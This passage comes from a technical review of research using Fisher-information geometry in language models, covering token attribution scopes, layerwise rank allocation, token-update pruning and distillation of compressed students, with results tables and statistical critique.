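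The Euclidean version reached at least 98 per cent of its targets on Llama-3-8B, so a nearly Euclidean direction shouldn't by itself have caused the misses there. The fixed component along $q$ may be responsible. It turned a solution about 18 degrees from $q$ into a step 60 degrees from it, making the part perpendicular to $q$ about five times too long relative to the part along $q$. The same rule distorted the solutions with $G$ much less, so the comparison isn't as conservative as the paper claims. Applying both solved directions unchanged would be a fairer test of $H$.

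On every model, the ratio was higher at the deepest layer than at the earliest. This is also surprising, because leaving out the Jacobian should matter less near the output, where few layers remain. The researchers propose no mechanism for the increase.

### Finding influential tokens

The attribution tests in *Jacobian Scopes* pull the output Fisher matrix back to the embeddings of the input tokens. If $J_t$ is the Jacobian from the embedding of token $t$ to the final representation, each score is the length of $v^\top J_t$ for some direction $v$:

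- The Semantic Scope uses the unembedding row of the correct next token, so it measures how sensitive that token's logit is.
- The Fisher Scope uses the leading eigenvector of $H$, the direction in which a small change to the final representation changes the prediction most.
- The Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final representation itself. Lengthening that vector multiplies every logit by the same factor and makes the prediction more confident.

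The Temperature Scope doesn't use the Fisher matrix, so it is a useful alternative to compare with the Fisher Scope. Both scores can be computed without the correct token, and each takes one backward pass.

To test the scores, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zeros. They measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next token and combined the three results into one number. A more negative value means that the prediction depended more on the highest-scoring tokens. They used 1,000 passages each from LAMBADA, a dataset in which predicting the last word requires long context, and IWSLT2017, a German-to-English translation dataset.

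The established methods were Input × Gradient, which multiplies each embedding by the gradient at that embedding, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual one. Each row of the table gives the better of the two.

| Model | Dataset | Better baseline | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | LAMBADA | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
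| | IWSLT2017 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | LAMBADA | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
| | IWSLT2017 | −1.36 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Gemma-3 1B | LAMBADA | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| | IWSLT2017 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | LAMBADA | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| | IWSLT2017 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | LAMBADA | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
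| | IWSLT2017 | −1.12 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 4B | LAMBADA | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| | IWSLT2017 | −1.34 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

*Jacobian Scopes* compares the best-performing Scope with the best baseline in each of 12 settings. It reports that the Scope did significantly better in ten and significantly worse in one, Gemma-3 4B with translation, while the remaining result was inconclusive. Because the best Scope is chosen separately in each setting, the wins are a combined result for the Fisher and Temperature Scopes. Choosing the best method on each side after seeing the results also slightly favours the side with more candidates.

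On its own, the Fisher Scope has a better average than both baselines in 11 of the 12 settings, but by only 0.02 to 0.11, with standard errors of about 0.01. It beats the Semantic Scope in all 12. It beats the Temperature Scope in five, loses to it in four and ties with it in three. The Fisher Scope is more consistent, since the Temperature Scope does poorly on translation with the Gemma models. But the results don't show that attribution needs the Fisher matrix, because the direction of the final representation often works equally well.

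This evidence is more independent of the method than the steering results are. The Fisher Scope measures how tiny changes affect the whole prediction, while the test removes tokens by setting their embeddings to zero and measures the probability of one word. But zeroing an embedding is an unnatural change, and the model may respond to it differently than to a missing word.

The researchers also tried using more eigenvectors of $H$ with Llama-3.2 1B on LAMBADA. Going from one direction to 256 improved the result only marginally and took 256 times as many backward passes, so estimating the trace more fully would probably add little on this task. The test doesn't show that one direction accounts for most of the metric's trace, because it depends only on which tokens rank highest.

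### Allocating rank across layers

One way to compress a model is to replace its weight matrices with low-rank approximations. Mudarisov and colleagues choose each layer's rank from the spectrum of $G$, using the rule described earlier that discards at most a share $\tau$ of the trace. For example, with eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, a layer keeps three directions at $\tau = 0.2$ and four at $\tau = 0.1$.

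They tested values of $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.2 on their ten models, and compared the results with two methods that give every layer the same rank at the same overall compression. They measured the increase in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. The uneven allocation helped most at $\tau = 0.05$ and $0.1$, on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-3-7B. The advantage was smaller on some of the larger Llama and Gemma models, which the researchers attribute to similar spectra across those models' layers.

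Giving every layer the same rank is a weak baseline for judging the metric. Other measurements, such as the spectra of the layers' activations or weights, could also help identify which layers tolerate more compression, and the experiment doesn't compare $G$ with any of them. Its results are stronger evidence for varying the rank across layers than for using $G$ to choose the ranks.

The theoretical guarantee is also limited, because the second-order bound given earlier applies to small steps outside the leading directions, and compressing the weights often changes the hidden states by much more than that.

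### Pruning token updates

In a second experiment, Mudarisov and colleagues ranked the updates that layers make to individual tokens and skipped the lowest-scoring 5, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. The metric's score for each token is the trace of its block for that token. All the structured criteria did far better than skipping updates at random. In the main comparison, the metric's score was competitive with attention weights and slightly better in several settings.

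Their appendix compares more substitutes for the score, using the increase in cross-entropy because a few catastrophic failures can dominate average perplexity. The most informative comparison is with the trace of $J^\top J$, which uses the same Jacobian without the output Fisher matrix. The full score gave modest but consistent improvements over this trace, attention, and the gradient multiplied by the activation. The size of the hidden state was a less stable criterion, doing comparatively well when few updates were dropped but badly at the largest fraction.

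These gains may not justify the score's extra computation. The researchers don't claim that their score is the best pruning rule, and they note that direct gradient-based scores can be highly competitive.

### Training compressed students

The last experiment uses the geometry during training. Mudarisov and colleagues replaced the attention and feed-forward matrices of three small models (Qwen2.5-0.5B, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-360M) with products of low-rank factors. They then trained each compressed student model to match the predictions of the original teacher model. Compression ratios in the completed runs ranged from about 5 to 41.

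The experiments used three measures of the difference between the teacher's and student's predictions. Forward KL is the divergence from the teacher's prediction to the student's, and reverse KL is the divergence in the other direction. Skew KL is the divergence from the teacher's prediction to a mixture of 10 per cent teacher and 90 per cent student. A term added to each measure penalises differences between the student's hidden states and the teacher's.

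Ideally, this term would be $\tfrac12\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h$, where $\delta h$ is the difference between the two states. The implementation instead feeds each middle-layer state directly into the teacher's final normalisation and unembedding matrix, skipping the layers in between, and weights the resulting difference in logits by the Fisher matrix. The researchers chose this for computational robustness and acknowledge that it is weaker than the full metric. The experiment therefore tests Fisher weighting without the Jacobian, much like the use of $H$ at middle layers in steering.

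The table compares 14 matched pairs of runs for each objective. A positive reduction means that the extra term improved the student's perplexity.

| Objective | Pairs improved | Mean reduction in perplexity | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 6 of 14 | −38.4 | −12.6 |
| Reverse KL | 9 of 14 | 21.3 | 12.3 |
| Skew KL | 10 of 14 | 59.3 | 8.6 |

The paper's summary table gives eight improvements for forward KL, but the individual results contain only six. The median is negative, so at least half the pairs got worse, which also rules out eight.

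The evidence for the other two objectives is modest. For one, nine of 14 pairs improved, and at least that many would improve by chance about a fifth of the time. For skew KL, one pair was tied and ten of the other 13 improved, and at least that many would improve by chance about one time in 22. But SmolLM2-360M accounts for 96 per cent of the total gain. Over the eight pairs from the other two models, perplexity fell by an average of about 4, from values in the hundreds or above.

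None of the students recovered well enough to be useful. Their final perplexities ranged from 324 to 2,408, while intact models of this size typically score in the tens or below on ordinary text. The best student used forward KL without the geometry term.
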